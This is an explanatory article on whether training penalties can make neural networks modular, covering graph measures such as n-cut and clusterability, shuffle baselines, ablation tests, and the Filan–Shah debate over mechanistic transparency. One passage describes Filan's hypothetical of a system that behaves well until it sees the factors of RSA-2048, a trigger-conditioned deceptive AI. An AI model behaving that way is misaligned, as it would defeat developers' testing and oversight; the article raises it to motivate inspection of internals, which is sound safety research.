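# Modularity in Neural Networks and Whether a Training Regulariser Can Enforce It

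## What modularity means and why researchers want to train for it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which are set by training on examples. Neural networks can label photographs, transcribe speech and write text. Their developers can read every number but usually cannot explain how those numbers produce a particular answer. A network is modular if it divides into parts that interact little, so that a person could study one part at a time. Ordinary training does not aim for modularity, and some researchers have tried to produce it by adding a penalty to the training process. Many of these penalties act on the connections between parts. It is much less certain whether separating the connections also separates the jobs that the parts do, and whether that makes the network any easier to understand.

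### How a penalty changes what training finds

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. If the weight between two neurons is close to zero, the first has almost no direct effect on the second, so the weights show which neurons are strongly connected.

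Training usually starts from random weights. The training loss is a formula that compares the network's answers with the correct ones and gives a single number, which is lower when the answers are better. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

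A low loss leaves a lot open, because many different settings of the weights can reach it. Shah (2020), in *The Precipice we're standing at*, an issue of his newsletter on AI safety research, includes a summary of work by Satrajit Chatterjee that makes the point vividly: large networks have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training examples outright, and can do so even when the labels are random. A network that has merely memorised will do badly on new examples, a failure known as overfitting. Researchers therefore often add a second term to the loss, called a regulariser, which makes training prefer networks with some chosen property:

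total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The coefficient λ (lambda) sets the price of the penalty relative to mistakes on the task.

A single neuron with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the second input is always twice the first, and the correct output is also twice the first input. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the output is right whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, so the pairs (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) all give zero task loss. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 4, 1 and 0.8 for these pairs. With a small λ, training settles very near (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest penalty of all the zero-loss solutions and uses both inputs. An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is 2, 1 and 1.2, so training moves toward (0, 1), which disconnects the first input.

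L2 pulls each weight toward zero with a force proportional to the weight, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and mostly leaves small numbers rather than zeros. L1 pulls with the same force however small the weight is, so it produces exact zeros. The pull also reduces accuracy. If the task loss is the average squared error and the first input's square averages 1, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.8 reduces the surviving weight from 1 to 0.9, which makes the outputs 10 per cent too small. At λ = 8, both weights are zero and so is the neuron's output.

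Dropout and pruning often come up alongside these penalties. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Pruning sets a network's least useful weights to zero, usually after training.

A modularity regulariser, like L1 and L2, adds a penalty to the task loss, and gradient descent minimises the sum. The penalty grows when groups of neurons connect strongly to one another. The hard part is choosing the quantity to penalise, which depends on how "modular" is defined.

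### Separate wiring and separate jobs

A module is a group of neurons that someone treats as one part of a network. This definition is deliberately loose, since any set of neurons can be grouped this way. A grouping matters only if it corresponds to something real, which it can do in two ways.

One sense of modularity is structural. A network is modular in this sense to the degree that its connections are strong within groups of units and weak between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses this sense, defining modularity as the property that lets a network be divided into subnetworks based on its connectivity. Anyone with the weights can check for it without running the network.

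The other property is functional specialisation, the degree to which a group does an identifiable job that other groups do not do, such as detecting edges or recognising one speaker's voice. This is the property that a person trying to understand the network would care about, because it lets them label the group by what it does.

A network can easily be structurally modular without its modules doing different jobs. Suppose an engineer builds a network from two halves with no connections between them, trains both to detect cats in the same photographs, and averages their outputs. The network is as structurally modular as it can be, but both halves do the same job. Knowing where the boundary is doesn't help the engineer understand how either half detects cats, and there are now two cat detectors to explain.

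This example is arguably unfair, since nothing in it encourages the halves to divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a task that did. Their network had two halves of 100 neurons each, and each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The obvious division of labour is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half only a yes-or-no signal for whether it is odd or even. The researchers then varied how many of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction the network could use, from one to all of them.

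The halves specialised clearly only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. On two of Béna and Goodman's three tests, specialisation began to rise once fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained. On the third, it rose from the start but stayed modest until the share fell to around 11 per cent. A network with roughly 18 per cent of the possible connections, which already counts as strongly modular on a standard structural score, could show little or no specialisation. These percentages come from one toy task and probably do not apply to other networks. The gap between structural modularity and specialisation is harder to dismiss, because the task had a natural division of work and each half received only its own digit.

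Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation. In their set-up, specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were tight. It also varied over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass. So even a correct label for a module may hold for only part of a computation.

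This is awkward for anyone designing a regulariser. A penalty on weights can directly increase structural modularity, with λ controlling the trade-off against task loss. Any specialisation that comes with it is a side effect and needs to be tested separately.

### Filan's proposal

One reason to train for modularity comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In his 2020 post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student, wrote that he wanted developers to be able to examine whatever system they had built and hold it back if it was dangerous. He saw most proposals in the field at the time as blueprints for building a safe system, whereas he had no such blueprint.

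Filan's argument starts from a doubt about testing. He supposed that powerful future systems would consist of something like neural networks, and that developers would train them on simulated situations. But it is difficult to simulate every situation that, for instance, the chief executive of Amazon might face. A trained system may also change the situations it meets, and other people may change their behaviour to exploit it. Another of his examples was RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew. A system in training in 2020 would never see the factors, but a system in the real world eventually might, and one could imagine a system that behaves well until it does. Filan therefore wanted a system's safety to be judged from its internal mechanism before its first deployment.

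In an earlier post, Filan had called the kind of understanding he wanted "mechanistic transparency". A tool would take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode, an informal outline of an algorithm. The outline could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided that each step broke down into smaller ones, until the smallest were simple enough for a person to work through with pen and paper within an hour. Putting all the pieces back together had to give the original network or something very close to it. The steps also had to be informative. Describing a 256-layer image classifier as "the first 128 layers, then the next 128 layers" is accurate but doesn't explain how it classifies images. Ideally, the steps would match the natural divisions in the computation and be reusable elsewhere. The field now called mechanistic interpretability has much the same ambition.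 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

Filan thought that trained networks might be opaque by default and that people would struggle to design by hand a network that was both transparent and capable. He therefore proposed regularising for transparency during training, ideally with little or no loss of performance. He expected this to work better if the penalised property was simple and mathematical and relied as little as possible on further machine learning. His post does not single out modularity, but in the discussion below it he wrote that he was working on how to make networks modular and how to identify their modular structure.

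He cited three pieces of research to support the idea that training could find transparent networks. One paper had found good solutions with a network's weights restricted to a small subspace of their possible values. Another had argued that many different models perform about equally well on the same task, which suggests that some of them might be easy to understand. The third was tree regularisation, which pushes a network towards behaviour that a small decision tree can imitate.

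Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter mentioned above, was not persuaded by any of them. He pointed out that the subspace in the first paper had to be random, and that simply using fewer neurons did not work. He objected to the second because a large number of examples does not guarantee variety among them. There are infinitely many prime numbers, for instance, but only one is even. Filan granted that the inference fails, though he still found it suggestive that so many good models exist. Both agreed that the third had produced only limited results so far.

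### The argument over cost

Shah objected mainly to the cost. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he expected making a network mechanistically transparent to cost far more than training it. He thought research on understanding networks was worth doing, but he doubted that developers would ever decide whether to deploy a system by examining its mechanism.

Shah argues that even perfect modularity would not remove this problem. In the best case, a network twice as large has twice as many modules of the same difficulty, so the effort of understanding it grows linearly with size. That is much slower than if every part interacted with every other, but the starting cost is already high. Shah first suggested that understanding a network might cost 100 times as much as training it, but admitted when Filan questioned the figure that he had made it up. His rough estimate from actual work was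 far higher. Training an image classifier on the ImageNet collection of photographs cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

Shah listed several reasons why this ratio was too high. Counting the researchers' time spent on training might halve it, counting the search for good training settings might halve it again, and counting data collection might divide it by ten. Even with all three adjustments, the ratio stays above 1,000. Filan replied that people working on the first classifier had to learn what to look for, and that later work would take less effort.

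He also challenged the assumption that the ratio would stay constant. Training costs grow faster than network size, since each training step costs more and a larger network may need more steps. Filan used published scaling laws for language models to derive a rough estimate that training cost rises as the number of adjustable parameters to the power 1.6. He flagged one step of the derivation as far from obvious, and Shah called the result reasonable. If the estimate holds, and if modularity keeps the cost of understanding proportional to network size, then understanding becomes less expensive relative to training as networks grow. But a ratio of 100 to 1 would fall to 1 to 1 only in a network about 2,000 times larger, and a ratio of 50,000 to 1 only in one tens of millions of times larger. Shah also did not expect the cost of understanding to grow linearly.

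One reason was that he thought human-readable modules would be hard to recognise even in a network that had them. People looking inside an image classifier already know about edges, ears and wheels. They have no such vocabulary for a system that folds proteins or analyses DNA, and still less for one that uses concepts no human has. Filan accepted that unfamiliar concepts would make the work harder. He was less worried about unfamiliar inputs, because specialists usually know what the data in their field mean. Once they understand the first modules, they know what the next ones receive and can continue from there. Filan also thought planning was more likely than vision to run on algorithms that a person could write down.

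Shah's other worry was that abstractions leak. A summary such as "this module detects cats" is never completely true, and a chain of such summaries can hide the fault that a safety inspector is looking for. Programmers understand their own code and still fill it with bugs. Filan suggested retraining each module separately to match the developers' description of it. He hoped the remaining errors would then be independent and would make the system somewhat worse rather than cause it to fail catastrophically. Shah answered that one could then replace the module with the description. He guessed that neither approach would work very well, because good descriptions without leaks probably do not exist.

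Wei Dai had raised a related doubt under the earlier post. He worried that a highly capable network translated into pseudocode might have too many interacting modules for any team to follow, and called the likely result "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Training for both capability and readability would, he thought, be harder and perhaps impossible. He had once rewritten a piece of compression software because he could not find a bug in the original, and his more readable version ran significantly slower. Filan hoped that training for some simple quantity would also make networks readable, so that nobody would have to measure readability itself.

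Filan and Shah disagreed about that hope, and their disagreement matters for every regulariser. Filan found it obvious that properties with neat mathematical definitions are easier to regularise for. Shah agreed that they are easier to compute and to push up or down with gradient descent, but he saw no reason to think that a neater definition would make the network more understandable to people. Béna and Goodman's experiments give Shah's point some support, since their structural property was easy to define and control but mostly failed to produce the functional one.

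### Does anyone understand a laptop?

Shah and Filan also discussed laptops as an analogy. Shah said he did not understand mechanistically how a laptop works, despite years of training in computer science and even though engineers build laptops to be understandable. Filan answered that he needed systems to be transparent only to their developers, and that laptops seemed to meet this standard. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone could explain, down to the individual logic gates, how a laptop loads a website.

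Filan and Shah meant different things by "transparent". Filan was content if people understood the intermediate subsystems and how they combine, even if different people were responsible for different parts and perhaps a small error rate replaced the details. Shah conceded that laptops are transparent to their makers in that sense and dropped the example. He had been thinking of something closer to 19th-century scientists trying to work out what a finished laptop does, though he admitted that the comparison overstated the difficulty.

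A third participant objected that laptops did not fall from the sky, since engineers developed them over decades and understood the parts as they went along. Shah replied by distinguishing two research programmes that the discussion had conflated. In the first, developers train small modules, understand each one, and assemble them into larger systems. They could then understand the system as well as a laptop company understands its laptops, but Shah expected it to perform much worse than a system trained all at once. In the second, developers train the whole system at once with a regulariser that encourages modularity. Its parts are more neatly separated as a result, but developers still have to work out after training what they do. Shah also suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system, study its modules, and reuse them in training the next one.

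### What experiments could settle

Experiments can't settle some of this disagreement. Deciding how much money is too much to spend on understanding a system is a judgement about risk, and the laptop dispute was largely about what "understand" should cover. Studying networks also can't show whether developers would hold back a profitable system after finding something alarming inside it.

Much of the rest is empirical. Researchers can train the same network with and without a penalty and compare both its modularity and its accuracy, to test Filan's hope that transparency need not reduce accuracy much. They can switch off one group of neurons at a time and see whether distinct abilities disappear, to test whether the groups have separate jobs. A study with human participants could test whether people find modules easier to recognise in a regularised network, by asking them to predict what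 each module will do on new inputs. Researchers can also test Filan's idea about retraining modules to match their descriptions, by checking whether the remaining errors are mild and unrelated to one another.

Testing the central claim, that the effort of understanding a modular network grows only linearly with its size, would require recording how many hours people need to explain networks of several sizes to the same standard. Filan conceded in 2020 that it was an open question whether mechanistic transparency was possible at all, but added that there was not much evidence against it either. On the practical question, some later opinion has moved closer to Shah's view. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described mechanistic interpretability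 as one useful tool among many. That is one researcher's judgement of the field as a whole, and it does not address how much training networks to be modular would change the effort needed to understand them.

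## Measuring modularity in the weights of a network

To test whether a penalty makes networks more modular, researchers need a numerical measure of modularity that they can compare across networks. The usual measures come from graph theory. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, and each edge can have a strength. Once researchers represent a network's weights as a graph, they can calculate how well the network splits into groups, though this measures only structural modularity.

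### From weights to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the final outputs. An edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph leaves out biases and any neurons that pruning has completely disconnected.

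Convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, required a different rule for building the graph. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. Filan and colleagues used the channels as nodes and set the strength of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting them.

A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The normalised cut, or n-cut, then has a short formula:

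n-cut = sum over all groups of (weight leaving the group ÷ volume of the group)

An edge inside a group counts twice in the group's volume because it adds to the degrees of two neurons in the group, while an edge that leaves the group counts once. A lower n-cut means a more modular network.

Take a single layer with four inputs and four outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
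| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Group A contains the first two inputs and the first two outputs, and group B contains the rest. Every neuron has a degree of 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so each group of four neurons has a volume of 12. Eight weights of 0.5 cross between the groups, for a total of 4. The n-cut is 4/12 + 4/12, or 2/3.

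The n-cut divided by the number of groups, k, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its group, if we first pick a group at random and then pick one of the edge-ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength. In the example, this probability is one third, which is also the share of the layer's absolute weight that crosses between the groups.

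If connections were independent of the groups, a group with a share s of the total volume would send a share 1 − s of its weight outside. Over k groups, these outside shares add up to k − 1, whatever the groups' sizes. The chance level is therefore about 1 for two groups and about 11 for twelve, which makes n-cuts for different numbers of groups hard to compare. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 alignment research programme, illustrates this with a deck of cards in which an edge joins any two cards of the same suit or the same face value. Dividing the deck by face value gives 13 groups and an n-cut of 10.4. Dividing it by suit gives four groups and an n-cut of 0.8 (the post prints 0.2, which is the contribution of a single suit). Suits would be the better division on any sensible measure, but much of the gap between the two n-cuts comes from the difference in the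 number of groups. A commenter on the post suggested dividing by k to put such figures on a common scale.

### Finding the groups

Unlike the example, a real network does not come with its groups marked, and it has too many possible groupings to try them all. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that usually finds a good grouping but is not guaranteed to find the best one. It has four steps.

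1. Write the edge strengths in a square table A, with a row and a column for each neuron, and put the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a second table D.
2. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). Give each neuron a number, and this matrix replaces it with the difference between that number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
3. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
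4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in space and look for k clumps with an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the eight-neuron example, the first eigenvector is 1 for every neuron and has an eigenvalue of 0. The second is +1 throughout group A and −1 throughout group B. For a neuron in group A, the weighted average of its neighbours is (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 1/3, which differs from its own value by 2/3, so the eigenvalue is 2/3. The neurons of group A are all at the point (1, 1) and those of group B at (1, −1), so k-means separates them immediately. The n-cut of any division into k groups is at least the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. Here that sum is 0 + 2/3, which the split into A and B attains, so no other two-way split of these neurons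 has a lower n-cut. This link between eigenvalues and cuts makes it possible to build a training penalty from eigenvalues.

### Newman's Q and the clusterability score

Another common measure is Q, which the physicist Mark Newman developed to detect communities in networks of all kinds. It is the share of edge weight that lies inside groups, minus the share that would lie there if every node kept its degree but connected at random:

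Q = share of weight inside groups − sum over groups of (group's volume ÷ total volume)²

In the example, two thirds of the weight lies inside the groups, and each group has half the total volume. Q is therefore 2/3 − (1/4 + 1/4), or 1/6.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a measure that could also serve as a training loss and that would count large weights more heavily than small ones. Their clusterability score, C, applies to a single weight matrix:

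C = sum of squared weights inside groups ÷ sum of all squared weights

The eight weights of 1 in the example contribute 8 to the total squared weight, and the eight weights of 0.5 contribute 2, so C is 8/10. The weights between groups make up one fifth of the total squared weight and one third of the total absolute weight.

| Measure | Example | Weights that ignore the groups | No connections between groups |
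|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

With k equal groups, the chance level of C is 1/k and the highest possible Q is 1 − 1/k.

Because C squares the weights, small connections between groups have little effect on it. If the weights between groups fell from 0.5 to 0.1, C would rise to 0.99, although those connections would still make up one eleventh of the total absolute weight. C also depends on how evenly the groups divide the neurons. If one group held 90 per cent of both the inputs and the outputs, a layer with uniform weights would score 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²).

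The chance levels for all three measures apply only to groups chosen in advance. An algorithm that searches for the best groups will find some that look slightly modular even in a random network, so the baseline for a trained network should come from running the same search on random networks.

### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues built that baseline by randomly shuffling the trained network's weights within each layer, running spectral clustering on the result, and recording its n-cut. They did this 50 times to get a range of n-cuts for networks with the same weights in each layer but in random positions. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels instead. Relative clusterability is how far the trained network's n-cut lies below the range for its shuffled versions. A network whose n-cut is lower than those of all 50 shuffled versions has a p-value of 1/51,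 just under 0.02.

An experiment with random data shows why the comparison with shuffled networks is necessary. The researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the average n-cut for twelve groups was 10.29, no better than that of an untrained network. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, but shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 9.33. The drop came from removing nine tenths of the connections, which lowered the n-cut however the remaining weights were arranged.

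When the researchers cut the number of random images to 3,000 and trained for longer, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the images. Each network then had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. Apparently the modularity came from learning, even when the data had no pattern, and not from gradient descent alone.

### Fully connected networks

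The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Filan and colleagues trained them on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then pruned 90 per cent of the weights. They trained five networks for each combination of dataset and regulariser and divided each network's neurons into twelve groups. Untrained networks of this kind have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. The averages for MNIST were as follows.

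| Training | n-cut before pruning | Its shuffles | n-cut after pruning | Its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

Every network trained with dropout or with no regulariser had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, both before and after pruning, and the same was true for Fashion-MNIST. So ordinary training produces a modest amount of modular structure in these networks. Without a regulariser, pruning reduced the n-cut of the trained networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98, so most of the reduction came from having fewer connections. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was three times as large with dropout as without it.

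The researchers also tried a stricter shuffle on some of the pruned networks, rearranging the non-zero weights only among the surviving connections. The trained networks had lower n-cuts than these versions, which had lower n-cuts than the fully shuffled ones. Both which connections survive pruning and how strong they are therefore contribute to the structure.

The L1 and L2 rows are harder to interpret. Some networks trained with L2 had n-cuts close to zero, normally a sign of almost perfect modularity, because a few small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. Such groups add nothing to the n-cut, so if eleven of the twelve groups are disconnected and the twelfth contains everything else, the total is near zero even if the working part of the network has no modular structure. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.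 This was sensible, but the L2 averages therefore exclude some of the networks that L2 produces.

Fragments may also explain the strange L1 figures. A pruned L1 network had an n-cut of about 10, while its shuffles averaged less than 3. L1 probably leaves only a few non-negligible weights, and shuffling them could easily create isolated fragments. If so, the gap is due more to the shuffles than to the trained network.

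Pruned networks gave similar results with four, seven, ten and twelve groups. With two groups, however, none of the 40 networks beat all its shuffles, and both trained and shuffled networks had n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.34, far below the chance level of 1. This is probably because the graph has layers. Cutting it between the first and second hidden layers leaves most of the weight on one side or the other, because the largest weight matrix connects the 784 input pixels to the first hidden layer. If weights had the same average size everywhere, this cut would give an n-cut of 0.34. Shuffling within layers cannot change that value, so the best two-way division reflects how the designer arranged the layers rather than what the network learned. The same effect lowers n-cuts for larger k, which is another reason to compare a network with its shuffles instead of with k − 1.

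### Tasks designed to split

Filan and colleagues suspected that modularity arises when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "halves-same" version, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In "halves-diff", the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network solving the second task could use separate groups of neurons to read the two digits and combine the results at the end.

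After pruning, the halves-diff networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. The halves-same networks averaged 8.92, against 9.04 for theirs. With clothing images in place of digits, the gap was 0.41 for halves-diff and 0.35 for halves-same, but the halves-diff networks had the higher n-cut. The prediction therefore held for relative clusterability but not consistently for n-cut itself. The tasks also differed in difficulty as well as in the need for parallel work, with networks reaching about 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST halves-same and only 92 per cent on halves-diff.

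Another experiment gave evidence against the related idea that regions of a network specialise in different kinds of input. The researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If each kind of image had its own region, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset alone. Instead, the n-cuts were between those for the two separate datasets.

None of this establishes what the groups were doing. A low n-cut on halves-diff is compatible with a group that reads the left digit or one that handles parts of both digits. Filan (2024) wrote in his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, that modularity needs some functional relevance before it is valuable for understanding a network.

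### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Results for more realistic image classifiers were mixed. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST without a regulariser had an average n-cut of 10.46 after pruning, higher than the 10.03 of their shuffles, so pruning had not made them modular in the relative sense. Before pruning, L2 reduced the n-cut to 8.05, compared with an average of 10.25 for the shuffles, which was the opposite of its effect on fully connected networks.

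A larger network called VGG, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, was reliably more modular than its shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning. Its n-cut was then 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles. Dropout is common in practice, but this sort of pruning is not. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same research, also reported exceptions on CIFAR-10. Of ten pruned, fully connected networks trained without dropout, only one was more modular than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were less modular than all of them. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of the test images correctly, so they may be a poor guide to networks that learn the task well.

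Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, comparing each with 100 shuffled versions of itself. Five had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled versions, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than all but one. This is the study's best evidence that modular structure appears in networks people use, although the team tested only one copy of each model.

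The differences were small, however. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80 against 8.21 for its shuffles, while ResNet-50 had 4.13 against 4.19. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Its architecture has parallel branches, so nearly all of its apparent modularity existed before training.

### Modular compared with what?

Golechha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and divided its neurons into groups with a version of spectral clustering adapted to a single layer. They described the groups as "highly enmeshed", which sounds like the opposite of Filan and colleagues' conclusion. With two groups, C was 0.6, where chance would give 0.5 and complete separation 1. C was lower with more groups. Grouping neurons by which weights changed together during training, instead of by the weights themselves, helped slightly.

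Even a score of 0.6 may overstate the network's modularity, because 0.5 is the right chance level only when the two groups are equal in size. A layer with perfectly uniform weights would also score 0.6 if one group held 72 per cent of the inputs and outputs.

The two studies used different baselines, so both conclusions can be true. Filan and colleagues tested whether a network is more modular than a random arrangement of its own weights, while Golechha and colleagues measured how close it is to splitting into separate groups. In the table above, the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout had the largest gap to their shuffles. Dividing their n-cut by twelve shows that about 70 per cent of a typical group's connection weight leaves the group, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled networks. The trained networks are reliably more modular, but anyone studying one group in isolation would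 still have to account for most of its connections.

Statistical significance makes the gap look larger than it is. The shuffles of a large network all have nearly the same n-cut, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. ResNet-50's n-cut was dozens of standard deviations below the average of its shuffles, but only 1.4 per cent lower. The 2020 version of Filan's research had already described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

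The studies also differ in method. One used absolute weights across a whole network, usually with twelve groups, and the other used squared weights in one layer, with as few as two groups. Converting an n-cut from the first into a C for the second would require the original weights. Still, their broad findings agree. The absolute level of modularity matters more than the comparison with shuffles to someone who hopes to understand a network one part at a time, and that level is low in ordinarily trained networks.

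### Measurements on language models

The experiments so far used image classifiers, and there are fewer published measurements of this kind for language models. Golechha and colleagues measured C in Pythia-70m, a small language model, before any training for modularity. C was again 0.60 with two groups. It was 0.24 with four groups and 0.12 with eight, slightly below the chance levels of 0.25 and 0.125.

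Scores below chance are suspect, because another pairing of the same groups must score higher. Suppose a layer has four groups of inputs and four groups of outputs. Rotating the output groups gives four ways to pair them with the input groups, which together cover every weight exactly once. The four scores must average 0.25, so at least one pairing scores 0.25 or more. The algorithm in the paper clusters the inputs and outputs separately and doesn't match them up afterwards, which may explain the low scores. Pythia-70m may well be as enmeshed as the scores suggest, but the scores for four or more groups are weak evidence for it.

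Language models also need a different kind of graph. Most of them are transformers, whose layers contain ordinary neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Every component adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, that any later component can read. A head in the first layer can therefore directly influence one in the fifth, and a graph with edges only between adjacent layers would miss that connection.

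In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated a strength for every such connection from the weights of seven models in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. The strength depends on how closely the directions in which the earlier component writes to the stream match those from which the later one reads. It runs from 0 to 1, and for randomly oriented components its average square is exactly 1 divided by the number of dimensions in the stream (768 in GPT-2 small). Between 70 and 89 per cent of pairs of heads were far from this chance level, some coupled much more strongly than random pairs and others more weakly.

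Wang also used these strengths to group the heads into communities. The chance level applies to individual pairs, so it does not show how separate the communities are. The communities do not seem arbitrary, though. In one model, a single community contained all five induction heads, which help the model repeat text it has already seen, and switching off that community removed 94.7 per cent of this copying.

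Other recent research uses "community" for groups defined by function rather than wiring. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) applied a standard community-finding algorithm to a network linking parts of Llama 2 models to skills, so its communities reflect shared skills. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that support the same computation. On 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. These groups could still be heavily wired to the rest of the model.

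Every weight-based measure here also takes the neuron, channel or head as its smallest unit. But in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found separable functions in combinations of neurons, even in networks where no division of the individual neurons could separate them.

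## Testing whether a group of neurons does a separate job

Weights show how strongly neurons connect, but researchers have to run the network to find out what a group of neurons does. Usually they also switch off part of the network and test what the rest can still do. This is called ablation. A group is necessary for a task if switching it off destroys performance on that task. It is sufficient if it can perform the task with the rest of the network switched off.

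These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a network contains two groups of neurons, A and B, and each outputs 1 when a photograph shows a cat and 0 when it doesn't. The network adds the two outputs and labels the photograph "cat" if the total is above a threshold. Half of the test photographs show cats.

| | Accuracy with threshold 0.5 | Accuracy with threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups on | 100% | 100% |
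| A off | 100% | 50% |
| Only A on | 100% | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.5, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can do the job without it. With a threshold of 1.5, A is necessary but not sufficient, because it takes both groups to reach the threshold. Yet in both networks A does the same thing and B duplicates it.

Showing that groups specialise therefore requires testing several groups on several tasks. The evidence to look for is a double dissociation, where switching off A destroys one ability and spares another, while switching off B does the reverse. Neuroscientists look for this pattern in patients with brain injuries. Béna and Goodman warn that even a double dissociation can mislead if it rests on damage to one area at a time. Single ablations are misleading in the network with the lower threshold, where removing either group alone has no effect but removing both reduces accuracy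 to chance.

### Are strongly connected groups important?

Filan and colleagues had found groups of strongly connected neurons but had not established what the groups did. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested such groups in several image classifiers. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 or 32 clusters, based either on the weights or on correlations between the neurons' activations. They then compared the part of each cluster within one layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

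Hod and colleagues measured a group's importance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when the group is switched off, and its coherence, which is how far its neurons respond to the same thing. To test coherence, they generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that a single image can do this only if the neurons respond to related features. They also checked whether switching off the group reduced accuracy much more on some classes of image than on others.

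Unusually many clusters were more important than random groups of neurons, but the average cluster often was not. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, the average cluster found from the weights was roughly 50 per cent more important than a random group. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was only about half as important as a random group. A few clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks apparently mattered a great deal, and most mattered very little.

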